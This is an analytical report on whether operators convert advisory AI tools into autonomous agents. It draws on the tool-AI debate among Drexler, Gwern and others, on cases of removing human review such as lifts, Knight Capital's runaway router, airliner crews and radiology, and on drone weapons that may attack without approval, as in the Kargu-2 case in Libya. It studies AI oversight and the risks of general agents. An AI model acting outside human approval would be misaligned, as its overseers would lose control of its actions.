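Shah agreed that services would come first but doubted they would stay ahead. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a task from start to finish had overtaken more structured systems. He expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could make one.

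In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why nobody would cobble services together into a general agent as soon as they could. Shah replied on Drexler's behalf that the services could already do any task the agent could, though he did not fully accept this. He also thought the agent might take longer to arrive, because existing training methods produced systems that plan over a limited time. Dai wasn't sure why the breakthrough for long-term planning should come later than the other breakthroughs services would need. Dai also said someone could convert the service that writes strategic plans by stripping out the part that makes the plans suitable for people and having it write plans for machines instead.

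Dai's objection seems stronger than Shah's on what operators will do, because it requires only one person who wants a single agent and has the parts to build one. It holds even if a single agent is no better than a set of services.

Language models are also less specialised than the systems Drexler imagined. One model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 Drexler accepted that this weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a collection of services.

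### A large predictor with a small adapter

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument in 2023 about which part of an AI system contains its intelligence. Developers first train a large model to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. They then adapt it into a chatbot or an agent through further training or written instructions. Barak compared the predictor to a forklift and the rest to a light adapter. He put the predictor's share of the computing work at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Part of the reason is that training requires a vast number of small adjustments, too many to make if the model had to act and wait for a result each time.

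Unlike Gwern, Barak expected agents and tools to specialise instead of competing. He agreed that agents are useful, and did not claim that people would always stay in the loop or that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. In his example, a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, gets nearly all of its intelligence from a predictor that doesn't act.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that people could very easily turn such a predictor into an agent and were under competitive pressure to do so. He and Barak could both be right. If an agent needs only a light adapter, an operator can make the agent with little work, as Tallinn said of his main loop in 2011. Barak's view is evidence against Gwern's claim that systems must act to become intelligent, but it doesn't weaken the economic argument for letting them act. The 99.9% figure also predates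 2024, when developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the predictor's share is probably lower now.

### Four questions that evidence could settle

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Karnofsky allowed for reckless programmers, Drexler expected machines to take over fast decisions, and Gwern accepted that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents. They still disagree on four questions that observation could settle, at least one kind of work at a time.

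1. Does removing the human pay? Gwern thinks it usually will, Karnofsky thought advice was generally more useful, and Drexler thinks it depends on how urgent the decision is. To find out, one could compare operators who do the same work with the same system, some with human approval and some without. The comparison would have to include accidents and lost customers as well as wages and time. If the operators without approval did better for several years and the others copied them, that would support Gwern.

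2. Do operators wait for proof of safety? One would need to know when an operator stopped approving actions, and what tests or operating records it had by then. If Karnofsky was right, the evidence should usually come first, and operators should bring back human review after a serious failure. An operator's word that it was confident isn't enough, since people under pressure can become confident very quickly.

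3. Does narrow autonomy lead to generality? Someone could follow systems that already act alone in one job and see whether their owners keep adding other jobs. It would also help to trace general agents back to their origins. If they came from broad advisers that somebody allowed to act, they could become common even while missiles and thermostats remained as narrow as ever. Drexler's model would gain support if buyers who could have either kept choosing bounded services over a general agent.

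4. Do limits hold? The limit might be a law, a contract, a company rule, a software setting or a design that is meant to make a model hard to convert. A limit that costs the operator nothing is a poor test. It is better to look at cases where a war, a deadline or a competitor made the limit expensive, and to check whether the operator kept to it, got an exemption or found a way around it.

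## What operators did with earlier automation

Machines could do part of a job alone long before language models existed, and several trades have records long enough to show what operators did with them. The longest record is for the passenger lift.

### Lifts kept their attendants for half a century

Lift attendants (called "elevator operators" in America) originally controlled the car by hand, lined it up with each floor and worked the doors. In this report's sense, the operator was the building's owner, who decided whether to employ an attendant.

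Push-button lifts that passengers could run themselves appeared in the 1890s, first in private houses and then in small apartment buildings. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the architectural historian Lee Gray describes how the lift maker Otis tried to adapt them to larger buildings. In February 1925 three Otis engineers applied for a patent on a car that stopped by itself wherever someone had called it. The attendant only pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car, but still had a panel full of switches. Gray thinks this shows a reluctance to remove attendants from large buildings. In May the engineers filed a version with no attendant, which used a weight sensor under the floor to detect passengers. A third design, for department stores, kept an attendant, partly to announce what each floor sold.

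By 1936 the lift attendant in New York did "little but open and close the doors," Bernstein wrote in *Vertical Traffic*, a newspaper report on the city's lifts. Most passenger lifts in Queens and nearly 60% of those in the Bronx already ran without an attendant. But Bernstein thought automatic lifts were unsuited to skyscrapers and expected Manhattan to depend on attendants for years.

Passengers were also wary. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900 and reports that people would walk in, look around and step back out to find the attendant. New York's lift attendants went on strike in September 1945, and both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day (Timaru Herald, *Lift Workers' Strike*, 1945). Henn says that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city 100 million dollars in taxes, and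 that building owners then demanded a change. The makers advertised lifts with pictures of children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, and added a recorded voice and a red stop button to calm nervous riders.

The strike probably hastened the change, but the machines were also improving. Stephen Nichols, an engineer quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, evidently not counting simple push-button cars. Even in 1950, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, an Otis construction supervisor named Joshua Shirley called operatorless lifts "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He wanted to put a television camera in each car and have someone run the lifts from a console. Otis eventually announced an electronic system that could handle the rush hour and cost only 2½% more to install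 than attendant-run cars, according to Time's *Goods & Services*. So in busy buildings, the wait between a workable machine and its general use was much shorter than Henn's fifty years.

Lift attendants resisted automation, but it made little difference in the long run. Pessimists Archive reproduces a 1953 report that a Chicago union with 4,000 members was starting a campaign against automatic lifts. According to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), New York had 35,000 attendants in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. That is a fall of about 9% a year.

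The same news item has enough figures to try the break-even rule, under which an operator drops a person who costs more than the losses that person prevents. The Empire State Building planned to spend 2 million dollars on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 of its 100 attendants. Its management expected to recover the money within five years, which implies savings of at least 400,000 dollars a year, or about 6,150 dollars per dismissed attendant. Once the savings had covered the cost of the lifts, each attendant would have had to prevent about that much in losses every year to be worth keeping. There was little sign that they did, as the police had no figures showing a rise in crime. However, some women refused to board an empty car, and some newer buildings had a doorman watch the lifts on television.

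The rule fits this case but leaves out the price of the new machine. An owner with working manual lifts had to spend 2 million dollars before saving anything, while the owner of a new building paid only slightly more for lifts that needed no attendants.

### Trading firms and chess players

In share trading, people were expensive and too slow. Trading firms stopped having them handle individual orders as exchanges moved onto computers, and Gwern argues that no high-frequency firm could bring many back and stay profitable. He also says that when something goes wrong, the people on hand may struggle to find the fault before losses grow.

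Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, is his example. In 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone approving each one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the American stock-market regulator, describes how the router failed:

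1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested it.
2. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. No second technician checked the work.
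3. On 1 August, from about 8:01 in the morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. Customers' orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending new orders after the originals were complete.
5. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a 2-million-dollar limit. Their monitoring program didn't display the limit, ran late under heavy trading and couldn't stop the orders.
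6. Looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg started there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

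Knight's staff were supervising the router the whole time, but they had no procedure for disconnecting it and no quick way to see what it was doing. The SEC criticised the lack of automatic limits on orders and of a second person to check new code before it ran, and required an outside consultant to review both. Karnofsky's view suggests that operators would bring back human review after a serious failure, but the SEC did not tell Knight to have people approve orders again.

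The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's 460 million dollar loss. If the check had cost 200 dollars in staff time and caught half of such mistakes, it would have been worth doing even if only one installation in a million went this wrong. By the break-even rule, Knight should have had the check, but it didn't. It had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars the previous October when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had then fixed only the system concerned. The rule describes what a well-informed operator would do, but Knight had never considered how its router might fail.

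Chess players had less to lose. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, some players began competing in "advanced chess", where each side could consult a computer. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people won games by picking among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human errors, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games. People's main remaining job was preparing openings for the program to play.

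Gwern gives no game results to support the dates. If he is right, chess fits Karnofsky's prediction that teams of people and computers would surpass people before computers alone did, but the teams were best for perhaps only a decade. Strength can also matter little to the people who set the rules. Ordinary tournaments ban computer help because players and spectators want to know which person is better.

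### Taxis without drivers, and drivers who stop watching

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after years of testing its cars with employees ready to take over. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo is both maker and operator, so it decided when to remove the driver, but it needed permission from state regulators. Its staff still respond when a car signals for help in a confusing situation, although they don't steer cars remotely in ordinary traffic.

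Regulators have also stopped such services. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the next year, while Waymo continued operating. Driverless taxis therefore lend some support to Karnofsky's view that operators gather evidence first, though the threat of losing a permit may explain this just as well as the companies' own caution does.

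Driver assistance is harder to classify. A system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes while the owner's manual requires the driver to keep watching, so the human is nominally on the loop, but some drivers stop watching. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot and reported in April 2024 that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether those warnings were enough.

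Even people paid to monitor automation sometimes stop watching it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television programme on a phone.

These drivers stopped supervising their cars without approval from the maker or any regulator. Doing so had no immediate downside, and every uneventful trip made watching seem less necessary. Drivers usually bear the legal blame for a crash, which should keep them attentive but evidently doesn't always. Courts have begun to divide that blame between drivers and makers. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death in a crash that occurred while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

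### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airliners have flown long stretches on autopilot for decades, and some have landed themselves since the 1960s. FLYER, an aviation magazine, describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands just over the controls. Airlines cut crews as cockpits improved, but stopped at two pilots. Most new airliners of the 1980s no longer needed a radio operator, a navigator or a flight engineer.

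European rules require two pilots on any commercial jet. Aircraft makers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for the agency using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. It concluded that a level of safety equal to today's "can currently not be demonstrated."

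One reason is that pilots sometimes fall ill. In one simulation study, the other pilot noticed the problem within about 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that was as reliable. Software that checks for senseless inputs would be slow to detect illness during the cruise, when even a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. The sleeping pilot can't take over at once, since grogginess may last up to 35 minutes after waking.

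A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, the pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks were another problem, because the plan called for up to two and a half hours alone with the seat belt fastened, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

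Among the more favourable results, crews who had just cut short a rest period handled a simulated engine fire as well as other crews did. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. The makers had also not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the study did not settle whether a better-equipped cockpit could be safe with one pilot. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA will need more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend going further.

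Gwern doubts that human pilots, whether one or two, make flying safer on balance. He points out that human error now causes most airline accidents. But accident counts leave out flights that landed normally after a pilot corrected the autopilot or a colleague. The pilots' federation IFALPA argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot. It has jobs to protect, but it can cite the study for EASA to support this argument.

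The two-pilot rule has held so far, but obeying it hasn't yet cost airlines much. Manufacturers hope to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, some of which carry three or four so that they can take turns resting. Rutten and colleagues expected no such benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they saw no sign of that. Without longer hours, an airline would pay for new equipment and training and still have the same two pilots on board.

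### Surgeons and radiologists

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, has been on the American market since 2000 and selects no actions. Its instruments copy the movements a surgeon makes with the controls at a console. Other machines do cut by themselves. Robodoc milled the cavity for a hip implant in a patient in 1992, and AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a path the surgeon has drawn. The surgeon makes the plan and can stop the machine in both cases, so these machines have narrow autonomy with a human on the loop. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one stage of gallbladder surgery on eight organs from dead pigs without anyone steering it.

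A hospital that let a robot perform surgery on its own would still need a surgeon in the room in case of bleeding, so it would save little in salaries. It would also have to show regulators that the robot could handle patients' bodies, which vary far more than aircraft of the same model.

Radiologists seemed more exposed because they work from digital images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals instead bought software that marks suspicious areas or moves urgent scans up the queue, and in most uses a radiologist still signs the report. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. European law makes a medical practitioner clinically responsible for each use of radiation on a patient.

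These rules allow some kinds of conversion. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a program that writes the report on its own when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports on all other X-rays. The hospital gives up review where the program is least likely to be wrong, which is consistent with the break-even rule.

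### What separates the two groups

| Case | How much speed matters | What one error can cost | Who usually answers for it | How easily people can measure performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Little | An injury or a death | Building owner or maker | Easily, from daily use in many buildings |
| Share trading | Often decisive | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The trading firm | Within seconds, in profit and loss |
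| Chess with computers | Little in slow games | A game | The player | Easily, by winning or losing |
| Driverless taxis | Little | One or several deaths | The company | Over many millions of miles |
| Driver assistance | Little | One or several deaths | Mostly the driver | With difficulty, because driver and system share control |
| Airliners in cruise | Little, except in emergencies | Hundreds of deaths | Airline, under strict regulation | Very slowly, because accidents are rare |
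| Surgical robots | Little | One patient's health or life | Surgeon and hospital | Slowly, because patients differ |
| Radiology | Some, for urgent scans | A missed or false diagnosis | Radiologist and hospital | Sometimes only years later |

Speed explains why operators automated share trading and air-defence guns, but it explains little else in the table. A 1950s inventor quoted in Elevator World thought automatic lifts were "as fast in operation as manually operated elevators", and a driverless taxi gets stuck in the same traffic as any other. Owners in both trades wanted to save a wage, and they could because the attendant or driver had no other reason to be there. A pilot who falls asleep is still on the aircraft, and a surgeon is still in the operating theatre, so the operator gives up some safety without saving a wage. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this difference because it counts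 only delay.

Whether operators remove the person seems to depend more on whether anyone can show that the machine is good enough than on how much harm its errors can do. Trading and some taxi driving have been automated, even though an error can bankrupt a trading firm in an hour and a taxi can kill someone. A taxi company can compare its driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers over a few years. Airlines would find a similar comparison much harder. If airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, an airline would need about 15 million one-pilot flights in a row without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that they are no worse. No regulator is likely to allow that many before it has the evidence, so the case for flying with one pilot has to rest on simulators and argument.

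Liability is the least reliable guide of the four. Knight was careless even though it bore its own losses. In aviation and medicine, the law also requires a licensed person to be present or sign off, so an operator who wants to convert a tool into an agent must first persuade a regulator. American states did change their rules for driverless taxis once companies had driving records to show, so such requirements may last only until operators have that kind of evidence.

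Removing the person did not produce a general agent in any of the eight cases. For example, lifts still only move between floors, and a router like Knight's can only trade.

### The tools that nobody remembers

These eight cases can't show how often conversion happens, because they are all well known. People write about lifts losing their attendants, but rarely about the spelling checker that still underlines a word and waits for the user, or the accounting program that still flags an odd invoice for a clerk. A list of examples collected from memory will therefore include too many conversions. It will also tend to omit software that acted without approval from the start, such as the fuel controllers that Yudkowsky mentioned, because people rarely notice it.

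A fairer method starts with a list made before the outcome was known. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) took the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census and traced them to 2010. Many had disappeared, often because people no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers. Telegraph operators disappeared because their technology became obsolete. The lift attendant, the favourite example of conversion, was the only occupation that disappeared largely because a machine took over the work.

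Bessen also looked back at a 2013 forecast in which researchers judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the day, including accountants and bank loan officers. Three years later, none had been fully automated. That is a short time compared with how long it took to automate lifts, and Bessen cautioned that future AI might do what earlier machines had not.

Bessen's count measures jobs, however, and a job can survive while a machine takes over some of its decisions completely. Cash machines pay out money without a teller approving each withdrawal, yet the number of full-time-equivalent bank tellers in America grew by 2% a year from 2000, because cheaper branches led banks to open more. Bessen's list shows that the occupation survived but not that withdrawals were fully automated. A test of the majority claim would have to start with a list of systems that only gave advice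 on some past date, then follow individual decisions. Without such a test, a prediction about one technology has the advantage that its author must choose the case before anyone knows the outcome.

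## The drone test proposed in 2012 and the record up to 2022

In June 2012, a commenter under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* proposed drones as a test of whether people would turn tool AI into general agents. Armies and security agencies were buying more drones, and people on the ground still flew the ones that fired missiles. The commenter compared a piloted drone to a tool AI and an autonomous drone, sent out by itself to "blast insurgents", to a "general AI", and suggested looking again in about ten years. If drones were by then doing alone what had once needed a pilot, the commenter would take this as evidence that people were willing to let their tools "drive themselves" for efficiency. If autonomous drones were killing people, the commenter thought this would settle that building only a tool offers no safety, because people would turn it into a general AI.

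The comment uses Amdahl's law and the Knight Capital failure much as Gwern does in the essay on tool AIs, so Gwern probably wrote it. The mention of Knight must have been added later, since Knight's router failed in August 2012, after the comment was posted. The comment seems to have drawn no replies, so nobody asked what counts as autonomous or whose drones to count.

The author expected the answer to be yes because of speed, and used Amdahl's law to illustrate this. If a human takes 10% of the time in a process, speeding up the rest can't make the whole process more than ten times faster. The comment also repeats a story that a former trader told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. A colleague had swapped a plus and a minus in a trading program, which began doubling its positions. The colleague took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, and the firm lost $3 million. His manager calculated that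 another twenty seconds would have bankrupted the firm. The firm had removed an automatic check that would have caught the error sooner, to save time after falling behind its rivals.

In that story, traders removed a safeguard under competitive pressure, but the safeguard was a piece of software, not a person. The story applies less clearly to drones, because a large drone may circle over a house for hours before anyone fires, and its crew's decision takes only seconds of that time.

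### What a yes or a no could show

Drones meet the test's weak condition if they do something without a pilot that needed one in 2012. They meet the strong condition if they kill people without a person approving the attack.

Meeting the weak condition would be consistent with almost anyone's view. A drone that lands by itself automates a routine task, and Karnofsky had already suggested that programmers might let a system skip human review of steps that had clearly worked.

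Meeting the strong condition would prove the existence claim for weapons. But a single flight by one army could meet it, so meeting it would provide little evidence about the majority and compulsion claims.

Neither condition measures generality, and the comment obscures this by calling an autonomous drone a "general AI". A drone that no longer needs a pilot to find a tank is more independent, but it can't do any more kinds of task than before.

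A piloted drone is also the reverse of Karnofsky's tool, in that the crew works out what to do and the aircraft does it. Changing one line of code would not turn it into an agent, because engineers would first have to build the judgement that Karnofsky's tool already has. A negative result in 2022 could therefore have meant that engineers had failed to build that judgement, rather than that armies had declined to use it.

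### How far a yes should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result should change someone's mind. Call one side the conversion view, on which operators remove the human wherever it pays, and the other the default view, on which people keep software as a tool unless they are confident that it can act safely. Then

odds on the conversion view after a yes = odds before × (chance of a yes under the conversion view / chance of a yes under the default view)

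Suppose someone gives the conversion view a 50% chance of being right and thinks a yes would be 95% likely if it were. How much a yes should change their estimate then depends on how likely a yes was under the default view. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Chance of a yes under the default view | Belief in the conversion view after a yes | Belief in the conversion view after a no |
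|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, for example, a yes after ten years of waiting raises the odds from 1 to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the probability rises four percentage points, from 50% to 54%. A no would have lowered it by thirty points, but anyone who holds these figures expects a yes seven times out of eight.

The commenter seems to have had something like the top row in mind. The middle row looks more accurate for the strong condition, because people who doubted that tools would become general agents had no particular reason to doubt that some army would let a weapon pick its own targets. Drexler, for example, expected people to keep the large decisions but hand over missile guidance. Under both views, the weak condition probably had a chance nearer 95% of being met.

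### Weapons that chose their own targets before 2012

Armies had already been using such weapons for decades. The Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that finds and attacks radar stations, dates from the early 1990s, about twenty years before the commenter proposed looking for such a drone. It could kill a station's crew without anyone approving the particular target.

The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980. It can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because sailors would have only seconds to respond. In automatic mode it has a human on the loop, meaning that sailors can stop it.

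Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can approve each launch or let the system fire on its own. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen. These deaths alone don't show that the machine made the final choice. Even so, a crew that has only moments to approve a launch, relying on the computer's label for a radar track, may add little judgement of its own.

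In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu points out that many munitions already reach human targets with nobody supervising them at that moment. A landmine, the crudest example, kills whoever steps on it, and no one treats it as evidence about artificial intelligence.

Given this history, simply finding that the strong condition was met proves very little, so the test needs a stricter reading. The comment's wording supports one, since it refers to tasks that "now would only be carried out by piloted drones". Radar-hunting was not such a task in 2012, but picking out a soldier or a truck in ordinary surroundings was, because somebody had to watch the video. On this reading, the strong condition is met if drones had taken over that judgement by 2022 and killed people on the basis of it.

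Engineers designed most of the older weapons, including the Harpy and the Phalanx, to act alone rather than converting them later. The Patriot is a better example of conversion, because its crew can switch it from one mode to the other.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case that may meet the test comes from the civil war in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described it in a March 2021 report. On 27 March 2020, the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, which had been besieging Tripoli. Its weapons included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM that explodes close to its target.

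The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The "or" makes it unclear which kind of drone made any given attack. The second sentence describes how the weapons had been set up, but doesn't identify a flight on which a Kargu-2 found and attacked a target on its own. The Panel mentions "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but the phrase appears to refer to Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems, which the Panel says a combination of piloted and autonomous drones defeated.

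Some of the coverage was more definite than the Panel. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, dropped the Panel's "or" and stated that Kargu-2 drones struck a retreating column. It did qualify its opening announcement that the age of autonomous warfare has arrived with "Or so it would seem." Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) stayed closer to the Panel's account, reporting that the drone was "likely used" and that the incident would be a first "if confirmed".

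Nasu noted that the Panel did not say for certain that the drones had killed anyone while unsupervised. IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* adds that the Panel did not establish whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whose article had started much of the discussion, wrote only that *if* anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone.

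Ozgur Guleryuz, chief executive of the Turkish company STM, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack and stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. The Turkish official Ismail Demir, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said that such an attack could not have happened because the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. TurDef also observed that the allegations came from people whose names the Panel kept confidential.

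These denials are weak evidence. Guleryuz was defending a product, and Demir was describing the rules of the Turkish forces. Neither addressed what Libyan crews or their advisers did with the drones near Tripoli. Nasu says the Kargu-2 can fly autonomously or under manual control and is designed to select and attack people using machine learning. If he is right, an operator could have converted it by choosing a setting.

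Outsiders would have trouble finding out which mode a drone used. The drone destroys itself, and the wreckage may look the same in either mode. An army that used the autonomous mode would have legal and political reasons to keep quiet, while a maker may want buyers to think its drone can do more than it can. The commenter's test depends on what people "learn" within a decade, and they may never learn whether the drone attacked autonomously.

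Jamming is the one good reason in the Panel's report for an army to drop the operator, and it is unrelated to reaction time. A Turkish electronic-warfare system called Koral jammed the drones on Haftar's side and made them useless. A drone that needs no data link can continue its attack under jamming. Neither Amdahl's law nor the break-even rule accounts for cases where the pilot can't approve anything because the signal doesn't arrive.

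Nasu thought the argument over whether a robot had killed someone missed the important issue. In his view, a commander can meet the legal duties beforehand by sending the drone only where civilians are unlikely to be. He was less sure about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, because image recognition may not detect an internal injury, and some soldiers can't throw their weapons away. That mattered in Libya, where the targets were retreating. What Nasu describes would still count as a conversion under the test, because the commander approves a place and a time, and the drone chooses whom to attack there.

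An annex to the Panel's report includes a page on a Harpy. In Nasu's comparison, the Kargu-2 would have been new because it was built to recognise people, whereas the Harpy looks for radar signals.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and the American fleet

Azerbaijan fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh for six weeks in the autumn of 2020, and its drones destroyed many Armenian tanks, guns and air-defence systems. The drones included Bayraktar TB2s, which crews fly remotely, and loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop. The war made these weapons famous, but it produced no confirmed case of one choosing a human target without approval.

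The Harop is evidence against the view that weapons only become more autonomous. Its maker developed it from the Harpy and gave the operator a larger role. An operator watching the Harop's camera feed can select a target or call off the dive, although the weapon can also home in on radar by itself. Machines of that period could reliably recognise a radar signal but not a truck or a command post, so involving a human widened the range of targets.

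Israeli forces used a swarm of small drones to search for militants in Gaza in May 2021. The drones divided the search among themselves, a job that would have taken several pilots in 2012. Journalists called this the first combat use of an AI-guided swarm, but their reports did not establish that any drone attacked without a soldier's approval. The operation is therefore good evidence for the weak condition but poor evidence for the strong one.

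The large American drones most closely match what the commenter described, since they were the piloted drones people had in mind in 2012. In 2022 a pilot and a sensor operator still controlled each MQ-9 Reaper, and a person still decided when to fire.

Gwern, by contrast, saw the American programme moving toward autonomy. The essay describes an air force that struggled to recruit and keep enough drone pilots, and operational pressure that was slowly turning the remaining ones into rubber stamps. It also argues that the Pentagon was retreating from officials' promises that the military would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers discussed weapons that people could audit afterwards and ethical principles such as being "equitable".

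The promises seem to have softened, though they were never as firm as some officials made them sound, since the Pentagon's directive of November 2012 already left room for autonomous weapons. The crews' actions are better evidence than the written promises. If the air force was that short of pilots, it had a strong reason to do without them, but over a decade it kept them for strikes.

The Reaper's situation helps explain this. It mostly flew where nobody could jam it or shoot it down, its crew usually had time to look, and a missile on the wrong house could kill a family and embarrass a government. Under the break-even rule, these conditions favor keeping the reviewer. It is also possible that the software wasn't good enough. And if Gwern was right about the rubber stamps, part of the human control was only nominal. The 2012 comment included a similar complaint, that memoirs by drone operators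 suggested carelessness about checking targets.

Outside of strikes, drones took over much of a pilot's work. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed American jet, landed by itself on an aircraft carrier, which is one of the hardest things navy pilots do. In 2016 the company Zipline began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda with small aircraft that flew their routes automatically. By 2018 people could buy a camera drone that followed them through trees and steered around the branches.

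### Where the test stood in June 2022

The weak condition was comfortably met. By 2022, drones could land on a carrier, follow a runner through a wood and divide up a search without pilots, which they could not do in 2012. Almost everyone should have expected this, so it is hardly evidence for either view.

The strong condition was not shown to have been met. The Kargu-2 may well have attacked people in Libya with no operator involved, but nobody had publicly confirmed such an attack or a death from one. The other candidates were weaker. If the Harpy or the landmine counts, weapons had met the condition long before 2012, so the fact that it was met is not evidence of what people did afterwards.

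In late 2021 one supporter of the conversion argument treated the prediction as confirmed, citing Libya and the Pentagon's softer language, while granting that the killings in Libya were only a possibility. That conclusion was premature, but it would be just as hasty to treat the lack of confirmation as a refutation. Suppose an unresolved case like Libya had a 50% chance of being the best evidence available in 2022 under the conversion view, and a 60% chance under the default view. Someone who started out 50% confident in the conversion view would then drop to about 45%.

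The record shows where people kept control of drones and where they may have given it up. The United States kept pilots in control of expensive aircraft in skies it dominated. The plausible case of operators turning a tool into an agent involved a small, cheap drone in a war with heavy jamming. By June 2022, the war in Ukraine had begun to combine small, cheap drones with heavy jamming on a far larger scale.

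## Drone autonomy in war and civil use from 2022 to 2026

By 2026, drones had become the main weapon of the war in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said in September that drones made 95% of battlefield strikes. A person steers most of the small ones, but both armies jam radio signals along the front, which makes it hard to keep that person in control. The armies' responses to jamming are much better evidence about operators than the single disputed case from Libya.

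### Why the radio link fails

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot. The pilot steers it into the target by radio. If the radio link breaks on the way, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone usually misses.

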